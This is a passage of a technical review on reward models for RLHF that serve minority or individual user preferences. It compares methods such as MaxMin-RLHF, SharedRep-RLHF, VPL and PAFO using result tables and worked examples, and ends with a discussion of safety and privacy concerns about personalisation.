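All three ensembles have the same error, well within the theorem's limit, but only the second has a member that a casual user could rely on. For a preference rarer than 10%, leaving it out gives the lowest error of the three. Unequal weights, which Halpern and colleagues allow, would solve the problem here, because a casual member with a weight of 10% would reduce the error to zero.

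Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee that any member represents the group. For example, ten equally weighted members could each pick the casual answer on a different tenth of the contested pairs. Exactly one member in ten would then pick the casual answer on each pair, as calibration requires, but each member would agree with casual users on only 10% of contested pairs. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that many different populations produce the same vote shares, and don't try to recover the real groups.

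They also prove that a developer can remove outliers, meaning ensemble members that disagree with the population unusually often, without losing much calibration. The aim is to exclude extreme views, but frequent disagreement doesn't distinguish these from harmless rare preferences. Suppose casual users are 10% of the population and disagree with the rest on 30% of pairs. An ensemble member with the majority's preferences disagrees with a random person 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.1), and one with casual users' preferences 27% of the time (0.3 × 0.9). If the ensemble is perfectly calibrated and the developer removes every member with more than five times the lowest possible disagreement, the casual users' preferences are removed, but the calibration error over all pairs rises only from 0 to 0.003.

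Halpern and colleagues build an ensemble by training one reward model on the vote shares, training the next on the remaining errors, and readjusting the weights after each addition. They built ensembles of up to eight members from Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, Personal-LLM, HelpSteer2 and TL;DR. In many cases, two to four members were enough to beat the lowest error possible for a single reward function, and the gains tapered off at around six.

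That benchmark is fairly easy to beat, because it treats a single function as predicting 100% support for whichever response it scores higher. On a pair with a 60–40 split, the function's error is at least 0.16. A Bradley–Terry model can predict 60% and have no error, although in practice these models often estimate such splits badly.

The members ordered new responses differently. On MultiPref, the rank correlations between their orderings ranged from −0.33 to 0.69. But without annotator identifiers, the experiment couldn't test whether any member matched a real group of people.

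The benefit to a user also depends on how developers deploy the ensemble. If they train a language model on each member and pick one of these models at random for each request, someone whose preference is shared by 10% of the training population gets a suitable response about 10% of the time on contested choices, instead of never. Showing the user several responses side by side would help more, if one member represents their preference.

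### A reward model for each group

MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, tries to find the groups. It needs to know which labels came from the same annotator, but not which group anyone belongs to. The developer chooses the number of groups, starts with one reward model for each, and alternates between two steps, a procedure called expectation-maximisation:

1. For each annotator, multiply together the probabilities that a reward model gives to all of that person's choices. Assign the person to the model with the highest product.
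2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it.

Suppose an annotator made three choices. One model gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and another gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The products are 0.224 and 0.162, so the annotator joins the first model's group. The procedure ends when the assignments stop changing.

The developer then trains a single language model. Before each update, the algorithm calculates each group's average reward under the current model, and the update raises the reward of the group with the lowest average. This resembles the worst-group objective used for reweighting, except that each group has its own reward model.

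Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with an impossibility result. Besides their bound on the reward model's parameters, they state one for the trained policy. The reward that a group loses, compared with a policy trained for that group alone, is at least proportional to

ε(1 − η) / β²

where ε and η are again the group's distinctiveness and share, and β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model. This bound, too, is larger for small and unusual groups. The result concerns training on a single reward model, but no single policy can be ideal for two groups that want opposite things, and MaxMin-RLHF also produces a single policy. It can only choose a better compromise.

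Their experiments include a rare direct test of how reward accuracy changes with a group's share. They used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with two sets of preferences and trained one user-blind reward model on each mixture:

| Ratio of majority to minority users | Minority's share | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 33% | 72.8% | 48.8% |
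| 6:1 | 14% | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 9% | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the accuracy loss occurs as soon as one group outnumbers the other. Accuracy on the minority's preferences falls 22 points when the minority's share drops from 50% to 33%, but only another 7 points when it drops from 33% to 9%. This fits the prediction that, for a user-blind model, being in the minority matters much more than the minority's exact size.

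The researchers then measured how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's responses to those of the original model. Across three pairs of groups, the second group's win rate was 45% to 46% after ordinary training on 10:1 data, 52% to 54% after ordinary training on 1:1 data, and 56% to 60% with MaxMin-RLHF. The 1:1 figures are probably the fairer comparison, since the mixed groups in the clustering experiment were equal in size. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

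In a smaller test with GPT-2, 80% of users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. These preferences are easy to reconcile, so the test is the best case for a single policy. *MPO* (2025) argues that balancing competing objectives, as MaxMin-RLHF does, makes training unstable, and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

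### When the worst-off group is small

Protecting the worst-off group requires an accurate estimate of what it wants. *SharedRep-RLHF* (AAAI 2026) argues that MaxMin-RLHF fails to provide one when the group is a small minority, because each group's reward model learns only from that group's data. In a replication of the film review test, the minority's results came near the majority's only when its share reached about 20%.

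The proposed remedy is a shared representation. The reward for group u is

r_u = φ · (B w_u)

where φ is a list of numbers that describes the prompt and response, B is a matrix that everyone's data helps to fit, and w_u is a short list of weights for the group. Each column of B can represent a trait such as brevity or positivity, and w_u determines how much the group values each one. GPT-2 describes a text with 768 numbers. A separate reward model would have to learn how the group values all 768 from its own labels. With two shared traits, the group needs only two weights that add up to 1, so a single number is left to learn.

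The paper proves that the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the whole dataset's size instead of the group's. That seems too optimistic, because the bound would be the same for a group that had supplied no labels, even though no data could then determine the group's weights. But the general idea is sound if a group's preferences are combinations of traits that other people's choices reveal.

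The experiments assumed that each annotator's group was known. In the film review task, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted mainly positive ones, with some weight on brevity. The extended version of *SharedRep-RLHF* gives average scores for both groups:

| Minority's share | Minority: MaxMin | Minority: SharedRep | Majority: MaxMin | Majority: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
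| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.567 | 0.670 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.767 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
| True rewards known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.848 | 0.848 |

The shared representation did better for both groups at every proportion. The two groups have brevity in common, which the method exploits.

The second task used school mathematics problems. The majority wanted short solutions and the minority wanted solutions that proceed through guiding questions, with both also giving some weight to correctness. These are win rates against a policy trained on the true rewards:

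| Minority's share | Minority: MaxMin | Minority: SharedRep | Majority: MaxMin | Majority: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.9% | 29.7% | 1.9% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 25.3% | 30.4% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 28.9% | 4.7% | 8.2% |
| 15% | 30.5% | 24.9% | 10.4% | 7.9% |
| 20% | 31.7% | 22.8% | 3.2% | 8.2% |

Here the shared representation helped the minority when its share was 10% or less and hurt it when its share was larger. A larger group may have enough data for its own model and lose something when its preferences are expressed through shared traits. But MaxMin-RLHF's results for the minority don't fall steadily as the minority's share shrinks, so random variation between training runs may explain part of the pattern.

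In a third task, based on chatbot dialogues, the majority was the worst-off group. The two methods' win rates differed by less than two points for both groups. But with a 1% minority, the majority's average score was lower with the shared representation (−0.329 against −0.119), so the shared representation doesn't always help the worst-off group.

### Can small groups be discovered?

Chakraborty and colleagues' procedure sorted all 60 annotators correctly after four rounds, but those annotators were split into two equal groups. This result doesn't show that the procedure would find three people with a rare preference among 57 others.

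*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) addresses the related problem of telling a minority from careless annotators. It needs several identified people to label the same pairs. It calculates how strongly each person's choices vary with everyone else's, then extracts the main pattern of agreement (the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix). People who usually agree with the others get a large weight, those who choose at random get a weight near zero, and those who consistently choose the opposite get a negative weight.

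Most minorities disagree with the majority on only some pairs, and in that case the weight alone can be misleading. Suppose annotators normally follow their own preference 90% of the time and the minority disagrees with the majority on 30% of pairs. A minority annotator then picks the majority's favourite 66% of the time, the same rate as a careless majority annotator who chooses against their own preference 34% of the time.

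| Two annotators compared | How often they agree |
|---|---|
| Minority annotator and typical majority annotator | 63% |
| Careless annotator and typical majority annotator | 63% |
| Two minority annotators | 82% |
| Two careless annotators | 55% |

A minority preference can be detected only through agreement among the people who hold it, so at least two of them have to label the same pairs. Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people judging the movements of virtual robots. If 5% of the population holds a preference, a random crowd of 15 has a 17% chance of including two or more people who hold it. The researchers present their minority detection results as a proof of concept, and their method assumes that most of the crowd shares one view.

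The number of labels per person matters as well. Suppose the choices are the same, the minority is 5%, and the algorithm already knows exactly what both groups prefer. Only contested pairs provide evidence about a person's group. If the algorithm takes group size into account, one minority choice isn't enough to place someone in the minority, as in the earlier example of casual answers. The person needs at least two more minority choices than majority choices. MaxMin-RLHF's assignment step ignores group size, so a lead of one is enough (the table counts ties as coin flips).

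| Labels per person | Minority members merged into the majority, counting group size | Minority members merged, ignoring group size | Share of the small cluster who really belong, ignoring group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 16% | 22% |
| 10 | 29% | 6% | 44% |
| 20 | 6% | 1% | 79% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 99% |

Both rules fail when there are few labels. Counting group size merges most of the minority into the majority. Ignoring group size keeps most of the minority in the small cluster but also fills it with majority members who happened to make a few unusual choices, so that cluster's reward model learns largely from people who don't share the minority's preference.

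Twenty labels per person, about the median in PRISM, look adequate here only because 30% of the pairs are contested. If only 10% are, sorting that takes group size into account puts half of the minority in the majority's group, even with 20 labels each. Real algorithms also have to learn the groups' preferences while sorting people into them, and the developer has to guess the number of groups. With two clusters and the five styles of the DSP population, the second cluster would probably go to the 25% who want business answers, leaving the three rare styles without a reward model of their own.

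## Does telling the reward model about the user close the gap?

Information about the user can close much of the gap, at least in simulations. In Zhao and colleagues' simulated populations, a reward model with a learned embedding for each user narrowed the accuracy gap between the majority and minority groups from 47 points to 9 on DSP and from 31 to 19 on Personal-LLM. Their training method, PAFO, narrowed it further, to 4 points on DSP and 16 on Personal-LLM. Other user-conditioned designs did little for the minority. In a 2026 test on real people, the best one gained less than two points on average.

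### How the designs learn about a user

One person's choices are usually too few to train a reward model, so every design also borrows from other people's data.

| Design | What it receives about the user | What users share | What a new user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | An identifier | A generic embedding and the language model | The generic embedding |
| VPL | Several past choices | An encoder and a reward model | An estimate from a few choices |
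| GPO | Several past choices | A predictor trained across many groups | A prediction from a few choices |
| Low-rank models | Weights fitted to past choices | A small set of basic reward functions | Weights fitted to a few choices |

P-RLHF comes from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. In its simplest version, each known user has an embedding with two parts:

user's embedding = generic embedding + personal offset

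The language model processes this embedding like a few extra words in front of the prompt. Each preference pair counts twice in training, once with the user's embedding and once with the generic one:

loss = α × loss(user's embedding) + (1 − α) × loss(generic embedding)

The generic part learns what people usually prefer, and the offset adjusts for how this user differs. The earlier toy model of interference had a similar structure, in which the shared part at first pushed the minority's margin the wrong way. A new user has no offset, so the model initially treats someone with a rare preference as if they had the common one.

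The offsets can work well when each user supplies plenty of data. In one test, the researchers took ten TL;DR annotators who had each labelled many comparisons and replaced their choices with simulated ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. The language model trained on these choices wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. The paper counts this as ideal behaviour because an empty summary is the shortest possible, though few people who like short summaries would want an empty one.

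VPL needs no identifier. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer the user's preferences from past choices:

1. A language model converts each of the user's past preference pairs into an embedding.
2. An encoder combines these into a normal distribution over z, a short list of numbers that describes the user.
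3. The reward model takes a z drawn from this distribution, along with a new prompt and response, and outputs a score.

The training loss is the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty for how far the user's distribution departs from a standard distribution shared by all users. With two simulated users, one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty, a small VPL model reached 75% accuracy on pairs where they could disagree, while a user-blind model reached 50%. With four users, the VPL model reached 61% and the user-blind model 53%.

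The penalty also explains how VPL can fail. If the encoder gives every user the same distribution, the penalty can fall to zero, but the reward model then has no way to distinguish users. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found this problem, called posterior collapse, in VPL, where the embeddings of users with different preferences became indistinguishable. Posterior collapse would explain why VPL did no better than a user-blind model on Personal-LLM in Dong and colleagues' experiments.

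*Group Preference Optimization* (GPO, 2023) describes a small transformer that learns to predict a group's preferences from examples. Each training step picks a group at random, gives the transformer some of that group's preferences as examples, and trains it to predict the rest. After training on many groups, the transformer can make predictions for a new group from examples without further training.

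The algorithm picks every group equally often, so the amount of training a rare preference type gets depends on how groups are defined. If each type is a group, a rare type gets as much training as a common one, but if each user is a group, a type held by 5% of users gets 5% of the training.

In all these designs, the training loss depends little on what distinguishes users with rare preferences. If people choose consistently and opinion on a pair divides evenly, a user-blind model's average loss is at best 0.69, and perfect knowledge of the user would reduce it to zero. If only 5% of people disagree with the rest, the best user-blind loss is 0.20, so learning who they are can reduce the loss much less. VPL's results fit this pattern. On P-SOUPS, where users disagree about evenly, it reached 62% accuracy with the largest training set, compared with 49% for the user-blind model.

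### When a taste lies outside the basis

Low-rank reward models apply the shared-trait idea of SharedRep-RLHF to individual users. The reward for user u is

r_u = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Kφ_K

where each φ is a basic reward function that everyone shares and each w is the weight this user gives it. A few choices may be enough to estimate a new user's K weights. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, used ten answers per user, and their personalised responses beat the default responses of GPT-4o in 67% of human comparisons. *LoRe* (2025) also reports better predictions for new users than its baselines.

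The saving in data comes at the cost of flexibility. Imagine 100 users, each of whom cares about only one trait, and three preference pairs that each differ in one trait. The table gives the users' true margins:

| Users | Short over long | Formal over casual | Joke over no joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 who care about length | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 who care about formality | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 who care about humour | 0 | 0 | 1 |

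With two basic functions, one for brevity and one for formality, the model can only produce margins of the form (w₁, w₂, 0). The last margin is always zero, so the model's predictions for the five humour lovers are no better than chance, no matter how many choices they supply. These two functions are still the best possible pair by squared error, reproducing 95% of the total in the table. A third function would solve the problem, but a developer who looked only at the average might not see a need for it.

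Some versions require weights that are never negative and add up to 1, which can lower accuracy further. Suppose a user likes long, casual answers, so the true margins are (−1, −1, 0). The model can produce only margins of the form (w, 1 − w, 0), which have the wrong sign on both of the first two pairs unless one weight is zero. Accuracy on these two pairs can therefore fall to zero, even though both traits are in the basis.

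Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, follow this rule but allow for uncertainty about the user. Their method, VRF, infers a distribution from the user's past choices, as VPL does, and gives more weight to the basic functions whose own distributions lie closest to it. When the basic functions disagree about a pair, VRF shrinks the margin:

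adjusted margin = μ / √(1 + πs² / 8)

μ is the weighted average of the functions' margins and s² is their weighted variance. If two equally weighted functions give margins of 2 and −1, the average is 0.5 and the adjusted margin is 0.36. The adjustment lowers the predicted probability from 62% to 59%.

The adjustment gives ambiguous pairs less influence on training, which makes sense when a user's choices are noisy. But a user with a rare taste may match none of the basic functions well and end up with weights spread across several. That user's pairs could then count for less in training, even if the choices are consistent.

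Lee and colleagues got the best average accuracy with eight basic functions on Personal-LLM and 12 on PRISM. VRF averaged 95% on their most diverse Personal-LLM population, which has nearly ten distinct preferences, one for each underlying reward model. The average could be that high even if accuracy were only 75% for two of the ten preferences and perfect for the rest.

### Separating conflict from interference

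The experiments of Zhao and colleagues help show how much of the gap comes from a lack of user information and how much from sharing one model:

| Reward model | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no user information | 56.67% | 87.88% | 31.47% | 78.76% |
| P-RLHF | 70.33% | 89.29% | 69.67% | 78.40% |
| P-RLHF, then minority data only | 86.67% | 74.47% | 82.73% | 49.41% |

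On DSP, P-RLHF raised minority accuracy by 38 points with almost no loss of accuracy for the majority. A model without user information couldn't do this on pairs where the two groups disagree, so user information must have removed most of the conflict.

Further training on only the minority data, with the same 20 pairs per user, added another 13 points. Because this step used no new data, much of the gain is more likely to have come from removing the majority's interference than from relieving a shortage of data.

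Part of it probably came from ranking the three rare styles above the two common ones for everyone, which alone would give 75% for the minority and 18% for the majority. But the model scored higher than both figures, so it still used some information about the user.

On Personal-LLM, user information added 14 points for the minority and the further training added 16, so interference seems to matter more there. But the 15 minority users probably hold only two or three distinct preferences, so a model trained on them alone has very few to distinguish.

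### How PAFO combines the specialists

PAFO is designed to keep the gain that separate training brings the minority while avoiding the loss it causes the majority. The goal is a Pareto improvement, in which at least one group does better and no group does worse.

1. Train a P-RLHF model on everyone's data. It already favours common preferences, so it serves as the majority specialist.
2. Train copies of this model further, each on one minority group's data, to create the minority specialists.
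3. Copy one of the minority specialists. This copy, the student, will become the final model.
4. For each training pair, find the user's group and calculate the margin that the group's specialist gives the pair.
5. Train the student on the user's actual choice and on the specialist's margin together.

The last step is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. Write q_T for the probability that the specialist gives to the user's choice and q_S for the student's probability. The two losses are

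distillation loss = −q_T log q_S − (1 − q_T) log(1 − q_S)

total loss = α × Bradley–Terry loss + (1 − α) × distillation loss

Suppose the student gives the right response a 70% probability on both a majority pair and a minority pair, while the specialists give it 75% on the majority pair and 95% on the minority pair. Training on ordinary labels would give both margins a gradient of size 0.30. With the distillation loss, the gradient's size is the gap between the student's and the specialist's probabilities, which is 0.05 for the majority pair and 0.25 for the minority pair. In effect, PAFO reweights the data during training, giving the most weight to pairs where the student is furthest behind the specialist.

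The paper's theoretical argument assumes that the specialist is always at least as confident in the right response as the student is. In practice, specialists make mistakes. If a specialist assigns the right response a probability of only 27%, the distillation loss pushes the student towards the wrong response, and only the Bradley–Terry loss counteracts this.

Zhao and colleagues also tested versions with parts removed:

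| Training after the specialists | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from the majority specialist only | 71.33% | 90.29% | 69.60% | 78.85% |
| Ordinary training instead of distillation | 73.67% | 89.53% | 67.40% | 77.84% |
| PAFO | 75.00% | 91.06% | 74.47% | 78.72% |

The middle row may be the best evidence of interference. Both students in that row started as minority specialists, with minority accuracy of 87% and 83%. Ordinary training brought majority accuracy back up, but on DSP minority accuracy fell to 67%, slightly below its level under P-RLHF. PAFO kept about a third of the specialist's gain on each dataset.

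In the job-hunting example, P-RLHF gave a literary user a 2% chance of choosing the rhyming answer. PAFO scored the rhyming answer 0.66 higher than the sober one, which corresponds to a 66% chance.

### How strong is the case for PAFO?

PAFO's clearest advantage over reweighting is for the DSP majority, where it got about 200 more of the 8,500 test pairs right. For the minority, it got 26 more of 1,500 pairs right on DSP and five more of 300 on Personal-LLM, and either lead could be due to chance. The comparison also slightly favors PAFO, because the reweighting baseline never used a weight above 1.3.

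Whether the result is a Pareto improvement depends on the baseline. On DSP, majority accuracy was 0.32 points higher than with P-RLHF but 0.04 points lower than with the plain Bradley–Terry model. The 0.04-point drop is about three pairs in 8,500 and hardly matters in practice, but majority accuracy is better described as preserved than improved.

PAFO considerably weakens the link between accuracy and popularity, but Zhao and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it breaks the link. On Personal-LLM, the slope of accuracy against support rate was 0.77 for the Bradley–Terry model and 0.42 for PAFO. On DSP, it was 0.68 for the Bradley–Terry model and 0.17 for PAFO. With PAFO, accuracy on Personal-LLM is still about 4 points lower for a user whose support rate is 10 points lower.

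A bigger obstacle is that developers need to know each user's group to train with this method. On Personal-LLM, the groups came from support rates, which a developer with one label per pair couldn't calculate. The exact threshold seems less important, since PAFO beat P-RLHF whether the minority was 10%, 15% or 20% of users.

Once trained, PAFO needs the user's identifier and some past choices, but not group labels. Accuracy rose when the researchers added past examples to the prompt, and the first example helped more than the second. All the test users were also in the training data, and their simulated tastes never changed, so the experiments don't show how well PAFO would serve a new user with a rare preference.

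### Results on real users

Gains are much smaller when the users are real. Lee and colleagues compared several designs on a simulated Personal-LLM population and on PRISM, with 623 known and 623 new users from PRISM:

| Reward model | Simulated: known users | Simulated: new users | PRISM: known users | PRISM: new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 90.3% | 90.5% | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.4% | 86.9% | 59.6% | 58.8% |
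| PAL | 88.8% | 89.3% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 89.4% | 88.6% | 60.4% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.6% | 95.1% | 62.1% | 61.6% |

On PRISM, VPL did slightly worse than the model with no user information, LoRe did about the same, and VRF did 1.7 points better overall. The test used a small language model (0.6 billion parameters), but an 8-billion-parameter version of VRF was less than a point more accurate than a small one trained the same way. In the simulation, Shenfeld and colleagues' reward factorization method did well for known users (94.4%) but badly for new ones (81.1%), who supplied only nine pairs each.

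Real people also choose inconsistently, which limits how much accuracy any model can gain. Average accuracy also doesn't show who benefited. It would rise by about 1.7 points if accuracy rose by 11 points for a minority of 15% and didn't change for anyone else, but also if it rose by 1.7 points for everyone. VRF beat its competitors both for new users with certain preferences and for those with uncertain ones, but uncertain preferences aren't necessarily rare.

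An earlier PRISM test of P-RLHF looks more impressive, though it measured the quality of the trained language model's responses rather than a reward model's accuracy. GPT-4o, role-playing each user, rated the responses at least as good as a standard model's in 62% to 66% of comparisons. Ties counted as wins for both models, and the test covered only 76 prompts from 20 users.

### Describing the user in the prompt

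The easiest option is to leave the reward model unchanged and describe the user in the prompt, but this has worked poorly. Yang tried three kinds of description on open reward models, covering 180 demographic groups: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, and a survey question with the group's answer filled in.

None of the descriptions reliably brought the models' opinions closer to the target group's, and most models matched the groups better without them. All three effects were statistically significant but small, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15. On a separate test of stereotypes, the descriptions made two of five models more likely to prefer stereotyped text and one less likely.

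These were older models that nobody had trained to use such descriptions, so newer ones might respond better.

A user's past choices reveal more about their preferences than a demographic label does, but they help only if the model can use them. Dong and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter language model three of the user's earlier comparisons, picked for their similarity to the new prompt. Accuracy stayed between 48% and 51% on all three of their datasets, no better than guessing. They attribute this to the model's limited ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Raw user profiles also lowered accuracy in *Personalized RewardBench*.

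### Does personalisation make models less safe?

Dong and colleagues warn of a "personalization tax", a fall of up to 20% on safety and reasoning tests after training on individual preferences. They started from a reward model that already did well on RewardBench, fine-tuned it on each dataset, and tested it again:

| Reward model | Personal-LLM: safety | Personal-LLM: reasoning | P-SOUPS: safety | P-SOUPS: reasoning |
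|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92% | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| One user-blind model | 83% | 75% | 70% | 58% |
| User identifier in the prompt | 83% | 75% | 70% | 54% |
| A separate model for each user | 88% | 83% | 82% | 77% |

Personalisation doesn't seem to cause the loss in safety and reasoning accuracy, since the user-blind model lost more than the separate models on both datasets. The loss evidently comes from fine-tuning on this kind of data, and contradictory labels may add to it when one model has to fit everyone. On TL;DR, where annotators mostly agree, the separate models lost nothing on either test.

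The figures for separate models are presumably averages over users, so they could hide a few models that became much less safe. For example, if a simulated user copies the cost model in the original Personal-LLM, a perfectly personalised model would learn to prefer harmful answers for that user.

### Which rare preferences should a reward model serve?

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that current training serves an average user who may not exist. Someone with unusual tastes in formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong on all of them. Average satisfaction can be high even when the model consistently serves a few users poorly. Gârbacea also calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, since the minority gains and the majority loses nothing. The PAFO results come close to that in simulation, but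 VPL's results on PRISM show that a personalised model can also be worse on average than an ordinary one.

The main objections concern what a model does with detailed knowledge of its users:

- It could tailor persuasion to a person's weaknesses, or gradually shift what that person wants.
- It could keep confirming existing beliefs, so that people stop encountering reasons to revise them.
- It requires data from which others could infer someone's health, politics or sexual orientation. Rare preferences may be especially revealing, because few people share them.
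- Auditors would find it harder to hold a company to a common standard if every user got different behaviour.

Another objection is that preferences are too unstable to learn. Gârbacea replies that some, such as preferred communication style, are fairly stable, and that models should treat these differently from passing moods. The distinction matters more for rare preferences, because a few careless choices can look like an unusual taste.

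Gârbacea proposes personalising within limits. Tone, length, format and level of expertise can vary freely, because they mainly affect the user. Value-laden or sensitive topics need safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred about them. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of third parties should be the same for everyone.

By this standard, how common a preference is shouldn't decide whether a model satisfies it. A model should write in rhyme for the one user in 1,000 who wants it, and it shouldn't invent facts even if most users prefer the invented version. That seems right, and it implies that a reward model can be too accurate. If it correctly predicts that someone will prefer a dangerous answer, developers shouldn't train a language model to give that answer.

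The limits are harder to apply to preference pairs than to stated wishes. A person who picks a short answer about a medicine over a long one may like brevity, or may not want to read the warnings. Both motives produce the same label, so an embedding learned from such labels can mix them. One way to separate them is to use a low-rank model, giving accuracy and safety a fixed weight for everyone and letting only the other weights vary between users. But this works only if the basic functions separate style from substance, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee this.
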